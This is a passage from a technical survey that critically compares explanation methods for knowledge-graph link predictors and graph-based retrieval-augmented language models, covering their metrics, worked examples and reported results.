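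CETExplainer reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.66 and beat both rivals. But Li and colleagues defined the correct explanations themselves, and every pattern they accepted contains a sensitivity edge, so giving those edges more weight was bound to raise the score. If the network actually relied on resistance edges, which Li and colleagues found hard to interpret biologically, the weights would help hide that.

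The weights can instead come from the model. In *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2026) learn one mask value for each kind of link between database tables and use it for all predictions. In one test, the correct label depended only on whether a record had at least three linked records of a certain kind, and the method picked out that kind of link and no data columns. Their networks label records rather than predict missing links, but the same idea could show which relations a link predictor uses overall.

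### RAW-Explainer's scorer and its random walk

Kubo and colleagues return to subgraphs because they think a few short paths are not enough to explain complicated relations. Their RAW-Explainer trains one network to score every triple for a given query, as described earlier. The network does not take the answer as input, so once trained it can score edges for queries whose answers are unknown. The method's new component is a loss term that uses personalised PageRank to reward connected edges.

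In personalised PageRank, a walker starts at a chosen entity and repeatedly follows random edges, favouring those with high scores. At every step the walker has a fixed chance of jumping back to the start, 20% on three of the graphs and 50% on FB15k-237. An entity's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there. Edges disconnected from the start get no visits, however high their scores. RAW-Explainer builds a subgraph from the most visited entities (500, or 250 on FB15k-237) and weights what lies inside and outside it separately in the loss. The walker can jump back to the query's subject or to any of the model's top few predicted answers.

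Those extra starting points make a real difference. Give all five Drug A edges equal strength, let the walker use them in both directions, and count how often it crosses each one:

| Walker jumps back to | e1 and e3, each | e2 and e4, each | e5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A only | 22.4% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Drug A or Disease B, equally often | 19.4% | 21.3% | 18.7% |

When the walker starts only from Drug A, the irrelevant side-effect edge ranks first, because a walker that enters a dead end must return along the same edge unless it jumps. When the walker also starts from the disease, e5 ranks last. This ranking uses no learned scores and takes only the predicted answer from the model.

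### A separate evaluator for cut-down graphs

A subgraph of 25 edges looks nothing like the graphs on which NBFNet trained, and the network may respond to it erratically. Kubo and colleagues therefore learn the edge scores against a second NBFNet, the evaluator, which they train on graphs with some edges missing. The chance of dropping an edge rises with its distance from the query's subject:

drop probability = min(*p* × distance, cap)

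On FB15k-237, *p* is 0.05 and the cap is 0.20, so the evaluator loses 5% of the edges one step away, 10% at two steps, 15% at three and 20% beyond that. On WN18RR, it loses 4% at one step, 8% at two and 10% beyond that.

They first compared an ordinary NBFNet with a simpler evaluator, trained with the same drop rate everywhere, by deleting random edges and measuring the MRR on validation queries:

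| Edges deleted | WN18RR, ordinary | WN18RR, evaluator | NELL-995, ordinary | NELL-995, evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.462 | 0.472 |
| 10% | 0.437 | 0.496 | 0.130 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.196 | 0.289 | 0.057 | 0.364 |

On NELL-995, the ordinary network loses most of its accuracy when only a tenth of the edges are removed. The evaluator's accuracy barely changes, so missing evidence can't explain most of that loss. The gap is much smaller on FB15k-237, at 0.310 against 0.342 with half the edges removed.

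Kubo and colleagues then gave both kinds of evaluator everything within a set number of steps of the query's subject. On WN18RR, going from three steps to four lowered the score of the evaluator with a uniform drop rate from 0.398 to 0.369, but raised the distance-based evaluator's score from 0.458 to 0.479. At ten steps, both scored about 0.55.

The distance-based evaluator is clearly more stable on partial graphs of this kind, but it is less clear that it suits explanations. It was trained with at most 10% or 20% of edges missing, while a 25-edge subgraph of WN18RR leaves out more than 99.9% of the 86,835 training facts. Its weights also differ from those of the network that users want explained. The choice of evaluator hardly affects the results. On WN18RR, RAW-Explainer's MRR with 50 edges was 0.489 with the distance-based evaluator, 0.483 with the uniform one and 0.479 with the original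 network. With 25 edges, the uniform evaluator did best.

### Results on four knowledge graphs

The main test gives NBFNet only the chosen edges and measures how well it ranks the true answer. Each cell below shows the MRR with 25, 100 and 1,000 edges:

| Graph | Plain random walk | PaGE-Link | Power-Link | RAW-Explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | 0.384, 0.462, 0.515 | 0.428, 0.442, 0.441 | 0.457, 0.445, 0.439 | 0.455, 0.499, 0.521 |
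| FB15k-237 | 0.013, 0.047, 0.180 | 0.149, 0.151, 0.151 | 0.154, 0.157, 0.157 | 0.117, 0.234, 0.299 |
| NELL-995 | 0.283, 0.394, 0.422 | 0.294, 0.298, 0.298 | 0.254, 0.256, 0.256 | 0.340, 0.392, 0.438 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.202, 0.345, 0.463 | 0.308, 0.308, 0.308 | 0.245, 0.243, 0.243 | 0.401, 0.459, 0.504 |

Kubo and colleagues tried seven subgraph sizes on each graph, and RAW-Explainer came first in 24 of the 28 comparisons with other methods, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. It was weakest on the smallest subgraphs from FB15k-237, where it trailed all four other learned methods. Entities there have 37.5 links on average, against 4.3 in WN18RR, so a 25-edge subgraph may not even cover the facts about the query's subject.

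The two path methods barely improve with more edges, partly because of the experimental set-up. Kubo and colleagues stopped each path search after three seconds, which they say can prevent PaGE-Link from using all the edges it is allowed. On FB15k-237, they also had both methods discard entities with more than 30 links, although the average entity has more than that. For YAGO3-10, they trained both methods on a fifth of the data because of memory limits.

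The ranking of methods on FB15k-237 also depends on how they are tested. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kubo and colleagues first fine-tuned NBFNet on explanatory subgraphs from the validation queries. PGExplainer then beat RAW-Explainer at every subgraph size, for example by 0.292 to 0.259 with 100 edges. In the 2026 revision, RAW-Explainer leads at that size by 0.234 to 0.212. Apparently, a network fine-tuned on small, scattered subgraphs can make better use of the ones PGExplainer produces.

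### How much the learned scores add to a random walk

The plain random walk in the table starts only from the query's subject and uses nothing from the model. Even so, it beat all four older explainers in 13 of the 28 comparisons, mostly those with 100 edges or more. It fails on FB15k-237, presumably because a walker has so many ways to leave each entity.

On WN18RR, Kubo and colleagues also gave the walk the same settings as RAW-Explainer, including the model's top two predicted answers as starting points:

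| Method | 25 edges | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain walk | 0.384 | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.489 | 0.515 |
| Walk with matched settings | 0.457 | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.504 | 0.521 |
| RAW-Explainer | 0.455 | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.521 |
| RAW-Explainer without its walk | 0.420 | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.439 | 0.435 |

The learned scores add at most 0.006 to the matched walk's result, and with 25 edges they lower it by 0.002. Kubo and colleagues correctly conclude that their method matches or beats the walk at most sizes, but nearly all of its advantage on this graph seems to come from the walk and the predicted answers. They ran the matched comparison only on WN18RR. The learned scores may well matter more on FB15k-237, where the plain walk performs poorly.

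The results were similar when RED-GNN replaced NBFNet as the predictor. On WN18RR, the plain walk beat RAW-Explainer at five of the seven sizes, including 25 edges, where it scored 0.391 to RAW-Explainer's 0.339. On NELL-995, RAW-Explainer won at every size but one. Kubo and colleagues suggest that their explainer may be overfitting to NBFNet's behavior.

A random walk uses almost no information about how a particular network makes its predictions. If it can match a trained explainer, a high MRR on the subgraph mainly shows that the subgraph contains useful evidence about the answer. It is much weaker evidence that the subgraph captures the edges this network used.

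### True answers and changed predictions

Kubo and colleagues look for subgraphs that support the true answer, but on WN18RR they also check how closely the subgraphs preserve the model's own results. They measure the absolute change in each query's reciprocal rank when NBFNet has only the subgraph. With 25 to 100 edges, RAW-Explainer has the smallest average change of any method tested, as low as 0.126.

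With 1,000 edges, the movement grows to 0.181, even though the MRR of 0.521 is close to the full graph's. This is possible only if the subgraph raises the ranks of many true answers and lowers those of many others, so that the changes nearly cancel in the average. The main test counts the upward moves as successes, although they also differ from the model's rankings on the full graph.

Deleting the chosen edges provides better evidence for RAW-Explainer. Removing its 25 edges from the full graph lowers NBFNet's MRR on WN18RR to 0.071, compared with 0.094 for the plain walk's edges and 0.133 for PaGE-Link's. NBFNet therefore needs something in those 25 edges to rank the true answer well, although the plain walk again comes close to RAW-Explainer's result. With 300 edges or more, deleting PGExplainer's choices lowers MRR the most.

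### Running time and readability

RAW-Explainer is fairly fast because it trains one scorer for all queries. In the 2025 version of the paper, it took 266 minutes to explain the FB15k-237 test queries. PGExplainer took 48 minutes, PaGE-Link 940 and Power-Link 9,577, or more than six days. But in Chang and colleagues' own test on the same graph, Power-Link was faster than PaGE-Link, taking 2.4 seconds per explanation compared with 8.0. They were explaining a different neural network, and path methods seem very sensitive to such details.

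PGExplainer is fast, but its explanations are fragmented, with three separate pieces on average on FB15k-237. Kubo and colleagues designed RAW-Explainer to return a single connected piece. In their WN18RR example, the model links "trademark" to the antacid brand Rolaids. With 50 edges, PGExplainer returned 13 pieces, while RAW-Explainer returned one around the two entities.

A single piece is easier to follow, but 50 edges is still a lot to read, and so is 25, the smallest size in these experiments. PaGE-Link's example about the two co-authors needed only three edges. A reader would struggle to keep 25 facts about a drug in mind and tell which ones the prediction depended on. On FB15k-237, 25 edges also recover less than half of NBFNet's accuracy on the full graph.

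## Explaining embedding models by changing their training facts

An embedding model scores a triple from its vectors alone, so there are no edges for a mask to act on. *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2024) points out that a person can't interpret a list of important vector components, which rules out rating those instead. The explanation therefore has to consist of the training facts on which the prediction depends.

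Lonardi and colleagues define a necessary explanation for such a model as the smallest set *X* of training facts whose removal, followed by retraining, pushes the predicted answer furthest down the ranking:

effect(*X*) = rank after retraining without *X* − original rank

Embedding models have no computation graph to limit the search. Every "treats" fact in the training data helps set the vector for "treats", so a fact about an unrelated drug can shift the prediction slightly. Lonardi and colleagues think it may be reasonable to search only the part of the graph connected to the subject, but this restriction is exact only under special conditions, such as fixed relation vectors.

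### The cost and noise of retraining

If an explanation can contain up to four of 20 candidate facts, retraining the model for every possible set would take 6,195 training runs for one prediction. Researchers therefore save full retraining for a final test. They delete the explanations of a few dozen predictions together, retrain from scratch and measure how far those predictions fall in rank.

That final test is noisy too. In *From Latent to Lucid*, Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026) chose 30 predictions that the model ranked first, so their MRR was 1, and retrained the model on unchanged data. The average MRR over ten runs fell to 0.84 for DistMult on FB15k-237 and to 0.74 for the embedding model ConvE on WN18RR. Some fall is expected because they chose only predictions that already ranked first, but a single retraining run still can't show that a deleted fact mattered.

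### CRIAGE and Data Poisoning: one fact at a time

CRIAGE, which Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh published in 2019, estimates the effect of deleting one fact without retraining the model. Lonardi and colleagues explain that it approximates the change in the training loss with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as linear near the current vectors. This gives a formula for the change in the prediction's score, which CRIAGE applies to every candidate fact to find the one with the largest effect. It considers only facts that share the prediction's object, so for Drug A it can return e2 or e4 but never e1. The approximation should be more accurate for an entity with hundreds of facts than for one with three, where each fact has more influence on the vector.

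Data Poisoning, also from 2019, began as a way to attack embedding models. It finds the direction in which moving the subject's vector lowers the prediction's score fastest, and shifts the vector a small step that way. It then rates each fact about the subject by

Φ(*s*, *r*, *o*) − *λ* Φ′(*s*, *r*, *o*)

where Φ is the fact's original score, Φ′ is its score with the shifted vector and *λ* is a weight. The facts with the highest ratings form the explanation.

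DistMult is a simple example because it scores a triple by multiplying the three vectors position by position and adding up the products. Suppose Drug A's vector is (1, 1), and the product of the relation and object vectors is (1, 0) for the prediction, (0.9, 0.1) for e1 and (0, 1) for e5. All three triples score 1. The fastest way to lower the prediction's score is to reduce the first number in Drug A's vector, say to 0.9. The score of e1 then falls to 0.91, and the score of e5 stays at 1. With *λ* = 1, e1 gets a rating of 0.09 and e5 gets 0.

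So a fact rates highly if its score depends on the same part of the subject's vector as the prediction does. This is a useful clue, but the method never estimates how far the vector would move if the fact were missing. If ten other facts also hold that part of the vector in place, deleting the fact e1 will change little. Data Poisoning can return several facts, but it rates each one separately, and CRIAGE returns only one. Neither can detect that e1 and e3 are substitutes.

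### Kelpie: relearning one entity

Kelpie, a 2022 method by Rossi, Firmani and others, tests sets of facts. Barile and colleagues describe it as having three parts, the first of which is a filter. The filter collects the training facts about the subject and keeps those whose other entity is closest to the predicted object, usually 10 to 30 of them. In the Drug A graph, Protein P and Drug C are one step from Disease B and the side effect is three steps away, so the filter drops e5 first.

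The second part estimates what deleting a set of facts would do. For e1, Kelpie creates a copy of Drug A with every fact except e1, learns a vector for the copy while all other vectors stay frozen, and compares the scores of the copy and the original as treatments for Disease B. Learning one vector from a few dozen facts is quick. (Lonardi and colleagues describe the retraining as broader, covering all the entities and relations in facts connected to the subject. Sun, Shi and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, also describe a copied entity, which they call a mimic.)

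The third part searches over sets. It tests single facts first, then pairs, and so on up to four, and accepts the first set whose effect exceeds a threshold. Within each size, it starts with the sets whose members had the largest effects on their own. If the relearned copies gave the same probabilities as the earlier Drug A example, the pairs would come in this order:

| Facts deleted | Average of single effects | Effect of deleting both |
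| --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e3 | 0.075 | 0.80 |
| e1, e5 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| e3, e5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Kelpie would find the right pair at once. But this pair is necessary but not sufficient, and Kelpie can't complete either path by adding e2 or e4, because neither includes Drug A.

The search doesn't always test every set. After testing one, it divides that set's effect by the best effect so far at that size. The lower this ratio, the more likely the search is to move on to larger sets. At a ratio of 0.25, it moves on three times out of four. Because this choice is random, two runs on the same prediction can return different explanations.

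Freezing the other vectors makes the estimate quick to compute but less accurate. Protein P's vector was trained on data that included e1, so it still contains some information about the fact that Kelpie is supposed to have deleted. Sun and colleagues also report that a mimic can overfit its few facts and rank the answer first whichever facts are missing. Their own method therefore compares scores instead of ranks.

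Barile and colleagues object to the filter. In their example, the model predicts that Barack Obama's nationality is United States. The filter gives the same priority to the facts that he was born in Honolulu and that he signed Obamacare, because Honolulu and Obamacare are both one step from United States. They propose favouring entities that belong to similar classes, which puts Honolulu first. They also group facts by the type of entity involved and test whole groups, which leaves fewer combinations to test. They report that these changes make Kelpie faster and more effective.

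### Testing sufficiency by transfer

One can't test whether e1 and e2 are sufficient by training an embedding model on those two facts, because the resulting vectors would mean almost nothing. Kelpie uses a substitute. It picks a set *C* of entities for which the model does *not* predict the object, gives each of them the candidate facts, relearns their vectors and measures how far the object rises in their rankings:

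effect = average over *c* in *C* of (rank before − rank after)

For Drug A, this could mean adding (Drug D, inhibits, Protein P) for a Drug D that the model doesn't predict will treat Disease B. If Disease B then rises to the top of Drug D's ranking, e1 counts as sufficient. But e1 isn't sufficient in the earlier sense, because on its own it gives a probability of only 0.10. The transfer works because e2 is still in the training data and has already shaped the vector of Protein P.

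This is a serious limit when the real reason is a path of several steps. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts (Paris, city in, Europe) in a graph where Paris is located in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe. The three facts together are a sufficient explanation. But only the first mentions Paris, so it is the only one Kelpie can transfer to another city, and the explanation stops at Île-de-France. They also note that the Kelpie experiments used ten target entities, fewer than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237. An average over so few may depend a lot on which entities the program draws.

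### KE-X: entropy as the measure of a fact

KE-X, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2023, rates candidate facts by their "knowledge information gain". Sun and colleagues report that it uses entropy to rate the candidates and extracts a subgraph with a modified form of message passing. In general, the information gain from a set of facts *X* about an answer *Y* is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*), the same form as GNNExplainer's objective. Any measure that uses only the answer's entropy shares that objective's weakness of rewarding confidence in the opposite answer. Wehner and colleagues criticise KE-X for lacking a clear procedure for reconstructing the model's behaviour. Independent comparisons are scarce, partly because KE-X's code has been unavailable.

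### KGExplainer: a connected subgraph and a second model to test it

Several chains of facts may support a prediction together. In an example from *KGExplainer* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024), a model predicts that Alibaba and JD.com are competitors. Both companies invest in retail, but this is weak evidence without the fact that both are in China. CRIAGE and Kelpie return separate facts, and a path method may return only one of the chains. KGExplainer searches for a connected subgraph that can contain both chains.

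KGExplainer starts with the entities within a set number of steps of both the subject and the object of the prediction. It removes each neighbour of the subject in turn, along with its edges, partially retrains the model and records how much the prediction's score changes. It keeps the *n* neighbours with the largest effects, repeats the process with their neighbours, and continues until it reaches the predicted object. The explanation is the subgraph formed by the entities it kept.

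To limit computation, KGExplainer retrains only on this local subgraph plus a border of adjacent entities. The vectors start from their trained values, and the vectors of the relations and border entities stay frozen. The search needs roughly 28 of these small retraining runs when paths have up to three steps, two entities are kept per step and each entity has about nine links. Ma and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per explanation on FB15k-237, compared with 28.5 for Kelpie and 15.1 for CRIAGE. Their version of FB15k-237 has 68,028 training facts, a quarter of the usual number.

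An embedding model can't make a prediction from the explanation alone, so Ma and colleagues train a GNN to imitate it. This evaluator reads the subgraph around a triple and produces a score *Z*. Its training minimises

(*φ* − *Z*)² + *λ* (average *Z* of random false triples − *Z* of the true triple)

where *φ* is the embedding model's score. The first term trains the evaluator to copy the model, but the second trains it to separate true facts from false ones, whatever the model's scores. The two models' accuracies are often close. TransE ranks the true answer first for 41.9% of FB15k-237 queries, and its evaluator does so for 41.0%. But for DistMult on WN-18, an older version of WN18RR, the figures are 9.5% and 16.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest that imitation can filter out noise. That would be good news for a predictor, but an evaluator that is much more accurate than the model it stands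 in for is a different model. Nor do equal accuracies show that the two models get the same queries right.

The later version of the work, Ma, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synergistic Path-Based Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, replaces WN-18 with a large biomedical graph, OGB-biokg. The main measure in both versions is F1@1. It combines recall (the share of the original first places that survive when the evaluator has only the explanation) with the share of all explanations that put the true answer first. The results for RotatE, the main embedding model they explain, are percentages:

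| Method | OGB-biokg | FB15k-237 | Family-rr | WN-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRIAGE | 50.0 | 41.0 | 20.8 | 63.8 |
| Kelpie | 49.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| PaGE-Link | 68.3 | 66.1 | 21.9 | 67.7 |
| Random connecting paths | 54.3 | 55.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| KGExplainer | 85.2 | 83.7 | 29.5 | 97.1 |

KGExplainer leads by a wide margin, but the test favors it because the evaluator was trained on subgraphs that surround both ends of a triple. Kelpie's facts about the subject may not connect to the object. More than half of KGExplainer's gain over PaGE-Link on FB15k-237 comes without combining paths. With *n* = 1, which gives a single path, it scored 75.7 with about five edges, as many as PaGE-Link used. With *n* = 2, it scored 82.0 with about 14 edges.

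The scores also imply something odd. Given F1@1 and recall, one can work out how often the explanation alone put the true answer first:

| Graph | RotatE | Evaluator, full local subgraph | Evaluator, explanation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGB-biokg | 17% | 17% | 82% |
| FB15k-237 | 42% | 39% | 77% |
| WN-18 | 29% | 29% | 96% |
| Family-rr | 39% | 36% | 27% |

On three of the four graphs, the evaluator is far more accurate with a small part of the evidence than with all of it. If the columns cover the same queries, most of the successful explanations on OGB-biokg support answers that RotatE did not rank first. The most likely cause is that the search starts from the true answer and returns a subgraph that leads to it, so the subgraph may reveal the answer. Random connecting paths also put the true answer first for about 61% of FB15k-237 queries, which is consistent with this explanation.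 KGExplainer still beats the random paths by a wide margin, so its search finds something useful, but a high F1@1 is weak evidence that the subgraph preserved RotatE's prediction.

Ma and colleagues also showed people explanations from four methods for 20 predicted family relationships, and they preferred KGExplainer's in 65 of 78 responses (83.3%). This is a strong result for plausibility, but on the same graph KGExplainer's explanations preserved only about a third of the model's original first-place rankings.

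### Leakage through frozen embeddings

Lonardi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to KGExplainer that they call data contamination. A sufficiency test should show what the model would predict if it had learned only from the explanation. But KGExplainer retrains the local vectors next to frozen ones that the model learned from the whole graph. Suppose a frozen border entity is a protein that interacts with Protein P. Its vector may already reflect that Protein P is linked to Disease B, so the retrained model can recover part of that information even when the explanation omits that link.

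Ma and colleagues argue that retraining on the whole graph takes too much computation, and that freezing the old vectors keeps the new ones in the same space, so their scores remain comparable. The 2025 paper uses the same procedure. Lonardi and colleagues accept that a small set of facts needs some context to produce meaningful vectors, so the leakage may be hard to avoid in any test of this kind.

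The final fidelity scores partly address this objection because they come from the evaluator, which receives only the explanation and not the border facts. But the evaluator's weights still come from training on the complete subgraphs, and the frozen vectors still influence which entities the search selects. One way to measure the leak would be to run the partial retraining with the context and no explanation. If the prediction still holds, the context is supporting it.

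### KGEPrisma: reading patterns without retraining

KGEPrisma, the method of Wehner and colleagues, avoids retraining during the search. It relies on the tendency of embedding models to give similar vectors to entities with similar facts. To explain a prediction, it proceeds in five steps:

1. Find the 40 training triples whose vectors are closest to those of the prediction.
2. Keep the pairs of entities that have the predicted relation, and make a false pair from each by swapping in a random entity.
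3. List the patterns of relations around every pair, such as "the drug inhibits a protein that is associated with the disease".
4. Fit a simple model that separates true pairs from false ones, and see which patterns it uses most.
5. Find the facts that match those patterns around the original prediction.

For Drug A, the pattern in step 3 would lead to e1 and e2. KGEPrisma can also present the pattern as a general rule or show the same pattern around a similar known fact, such as another drug and the disease it treats.

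In this procedure, the embedding model only determines which training triples count as similar and how much weight each gets. The labels "true" and "false" come from the graph, so KGEPrisma could find a pattern that is common among similar drugs but that the model doesn't use. Evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model therefore has to come from the retraining test.

In that test, Wehner and colleagues deleted each method's explanations, retrained from scratch and measured the MRR, so lower is better. One of the rivals, AnyBURLExplainer, learns logical rules from the graph and never consults the embedding model. The table shows the version of KGEPrisma that uses HSIC-Lasso, a nonlinear method, in step 4. The rows for Kinship, a small graph of family terms, come from the preprint, *From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024):

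| Graph and model | Nothing deleted | Random nearby path | AnyBURL-Explainer | Kelpie | KGEPrisma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
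| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Kinship, DistMult | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Kinship, ConvE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

KGEPrisma often does best, sometimes by a lot. Some of its lead may come from larger explanations, because the test deletes every fact in an explanation and sets no common limit on how many there can be. Kelpie can return at most four facts, while KGEPrisma returns all the facts that match its chosen pattern. An MRR that rounds to zero means the true answers typically fell below about 200th place, which is a drastic change for a handful of deleted facts.

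For TransE on FB15k-237, no method did much better than retraining on unchanged data. Wehner and colleagues found that the predictions TransE ranked first there were mostly links from an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City. For such a link, TransE's score −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖ reduces to −‖**r**‖, because subject and object have the same vector. The entity's other facts then have no effect on the score, so no explanation made of those facts could be faithful.

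On Kinship, TransE relied heavily on inverse relations, where a fact in one direction implies one in the other. Kelpie reliably found the inverse facts, and deleting them lowered the MRR to 0.05. KGEPrisma often returned other patterns, which Wehner and colleagues describe as sensible justifications that are less faithful to the model. One would expect this from a method that takes its patterns mainly from the graph.

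KGEPrisma ran about 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie on the Kinship dataset. It slows down around entities with many links because it has to list the patterns around them. Its distance measure also doesn't suit models whose vectors lie in a non-Euclidean space.

### eXpath: rules as reasons for deleting a fact

Like Kelpie, Sun and colleagues' eXpath returns a few facts to delete, but it also gives a rule as the reason for each. It first collects all paths of up to three steps between the subject and object of the prediction, and ignores the intermediate entities, which reduces thousands of paths to far fewer relation sequences. It then uses Kelpie-style mimics of the subject and object to discard the sequences whose first or last relation doesn't help the prediction.

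Each remaining sequence becomes a rule, such as "if a drug inhibits a protein that is associated with a disease, the drug treats the disease". Suppose 40 drug–disease pairs in the graph meet this rule's condition and 10 of them are known treatments, so the rule is right in 25% of cases. Because there are only 10 correct examples, eXpath multiplies this by 10/(10 + 10) to get a confidence of 0.125. It also uses rules about single properties, such as "a film in the anime genre is in Japanese".

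A fact can appear in several rules. eXpath combines them as

score(*f*) = 1 − Π (1 − confidence × weight)

where the product runs over the rules that contain fact *f*, and the weight reflects the fact's place in each rule. Two rules that contribute 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.70. The top-scoring facts form the explanation.

Sun and colleagues tested the explanations by deleting the facts they contained and fully retraining the model. They did this on four graphs with three embedding models, and report the average share of MRR lost. With one fact per explanation, the loss was 49.4% for eXpath, 49.2% for AnyBURLExplainer, 45.0% for Data Poisoning and 37.6% for Kelpie. It was 8.5% for CRIAGE, which has no results for TransE. With up to four facts, eXpath reached 66.3% and Kelpie 59.0%. The gap between these two was largest for ConvE on FB15k-237, where eXpath reached 32.7%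 and Kelpie 14.3%. Part of eXpath's advantage may come from the fact that it can delete facts about either entity in the prediction, whereas Kelpie can delete only facts about the subject.

Combining eXpath and Kelpie gave the best result, 70.9%. But the combination evaluates both methods' explanations of each prediction and keeps the one with the larger effect, so it could hardly do worse than either method alone. Because retraining is noisy, choosing the better of two results also raises the average by chance.

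The test also doesn't check the rules themselves. eXpath deletes only facts that touch one end of the prediction, such as e1, and the rule's confidence comes from counts in the graph. If deleting e1 lowers the rank of Disease B, that is evidence that the model depends on e1, but it doesn't show that the model connects e1 with e2 as the rule describes.

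## Scoring the facts a language model is given

A large language model can draw on a fact in two ways. It may have absorbed the fact in training, as an embedding model does, or it may read the fact in its prompt, much as a GNN reads its input graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for material relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt. When the material comes from a knowledge graph, the arrangement often goes by the name GraphRAG. *LSP-RAG* (2026) writes it as

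answer = LLM([*q*; *T*])

where *q* is the question and *T* is the set of triples that the program selected.

The subgraph *T* records only what the model received, so showing it to the user does not necessarily explain the answer. For Drug A, *T* might contain all five edges even if the model used only the protein path, or used none of the graph and answered from a textbook in its training data.

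Most of the facts a language model is given may have little effect on its answers. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 50 triples for each of 125 questions, always including the chain of facts that leads to the answer. Replacing all the other triples with facts about something unrelated changed the average score by 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer.

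### XGRAG: delete something and ask again

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, look for the facts that affected an answer by changing the retrieved graph one component at a time:

1. Retrieve a subgraph for the question. XGRAG does this with LightRAG, a fast GraphRAG program that uses a language model to build its graph from documents.
2. Merge duplicate entities, such as "Watch" and "Gold Watch". Two entities merge if they have the same type and the vectors of their names have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
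3. Generate a baseline answer from the merged subgraph.
4. Delete one entity along with its edges, delete one edge, or replace an entity's name with a synonym. Then generate the answer again.
5. Convert both answers to vectors and compute importance = 1 − similarity(baseline answer, new answer).
6. Divide every score by the highest score for that question.

Without the merging step, deleting "Watch" would leave the same information under "Gold Watch". The final step makes scores hard to compare across questions, because the top component gets a 1 even if deleting it changed only a word or two.

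Deleting an entity is a coarse test. Removing Drug A from the graph would delete e1, e3 and e5 together and break both paths, so the entity named in the question would probably score highest, without showing which fact mattered. Something similar happens in an example from O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". The question is what material Della's gift to Jim is made of, the model answers "Gold watch", and the top-scoring entity is Della. (The answer is wrong, since Della buys a platinum chain for a watch that Jim already owns, but XGRAG explains the model's answer and not the true one.)

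### KGRAG-Ex: does the chosen option change?

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, mostly medical ones. The system finds the shortest path in the graph between the entities in a question and writes it out as text for the model. It then deletes an entity, an edge's label or a whole triple from the path and checks whether the model picks a different answer.

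In Balanos and colleagues' main example, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because of too little amniotic fluid, and the model must classify the condition. The retrieved path connects the two problems through high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs. The model first chose "an association". It switched to "a sequence" when they deleted the blood-pressure entity or only the label of the second edge, but stayed with "an association" when they deleted the whole second triple.

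Doctors do call this condition a sequence, so two of the deletions corrected the answer. KGRAG-Ex presents high blood pressure in the lungs to the user as the most important condition for answering the question, but that condition apparently influenced the model by misleading it. Oddly, deleting a label changed the answer even though deleting the whole triple that contains the label did not. The model may have been reacting to a half-written fact rather than to missing information.

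A change in the chosen option is easier to interpret than a change in similarity, but this test misses partial effects. Deleting any one of the Drug A edges leaves the probability of yes at 0.80 or more, so KGRAG-Ex would mark none of them as important. Its advantage is that it needed only about 20 model calls per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that deletes pieces of text.

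### KG-SMILE: a simple model fitted to many deletions

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, delete random sets of triples instead of one component at a time. They generate an answer from each of 20 altered graphs, measure its similarity to the original answer, and fit a weighted linear model. In simplified form, it is

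similarity ≈ *β*₀ + *β*₁*z*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*z*ₖ

where *z* is 1 if a triple is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients *β* are the importance scores.

Deleting several facts at once partly corrects for redundancy. If each Drug A edge is present in a random half of the graphs, and the linear model predicts the probability of yes, the coefficients are 0.29 for e1 and e2, 0.27 for e3 and e4, and 0 for e5, compared with 0.10, 0.05 and 0 from single deletions. But a linear model can't represent that e1 is useless without e2, and 20 altered graphs are a small sample when the subgraph has dozens of triples.

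The evidence for KG-SMILE is thin. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested it on ten questions about a small diabetes graph, comparing its scores with a list of the entities that ought to matter. The average AUC was 0.878 with the language model at temperature 0, which makes it always choose the most probable next word, and 0.744 at temperature 1, which adds randomness. They also report that the linear model fits the similarities perfectly, with errors around 10⁻¹⁶. A fit that exact probably means the linear model had enough coefficients to reproduce any 20 numbers.

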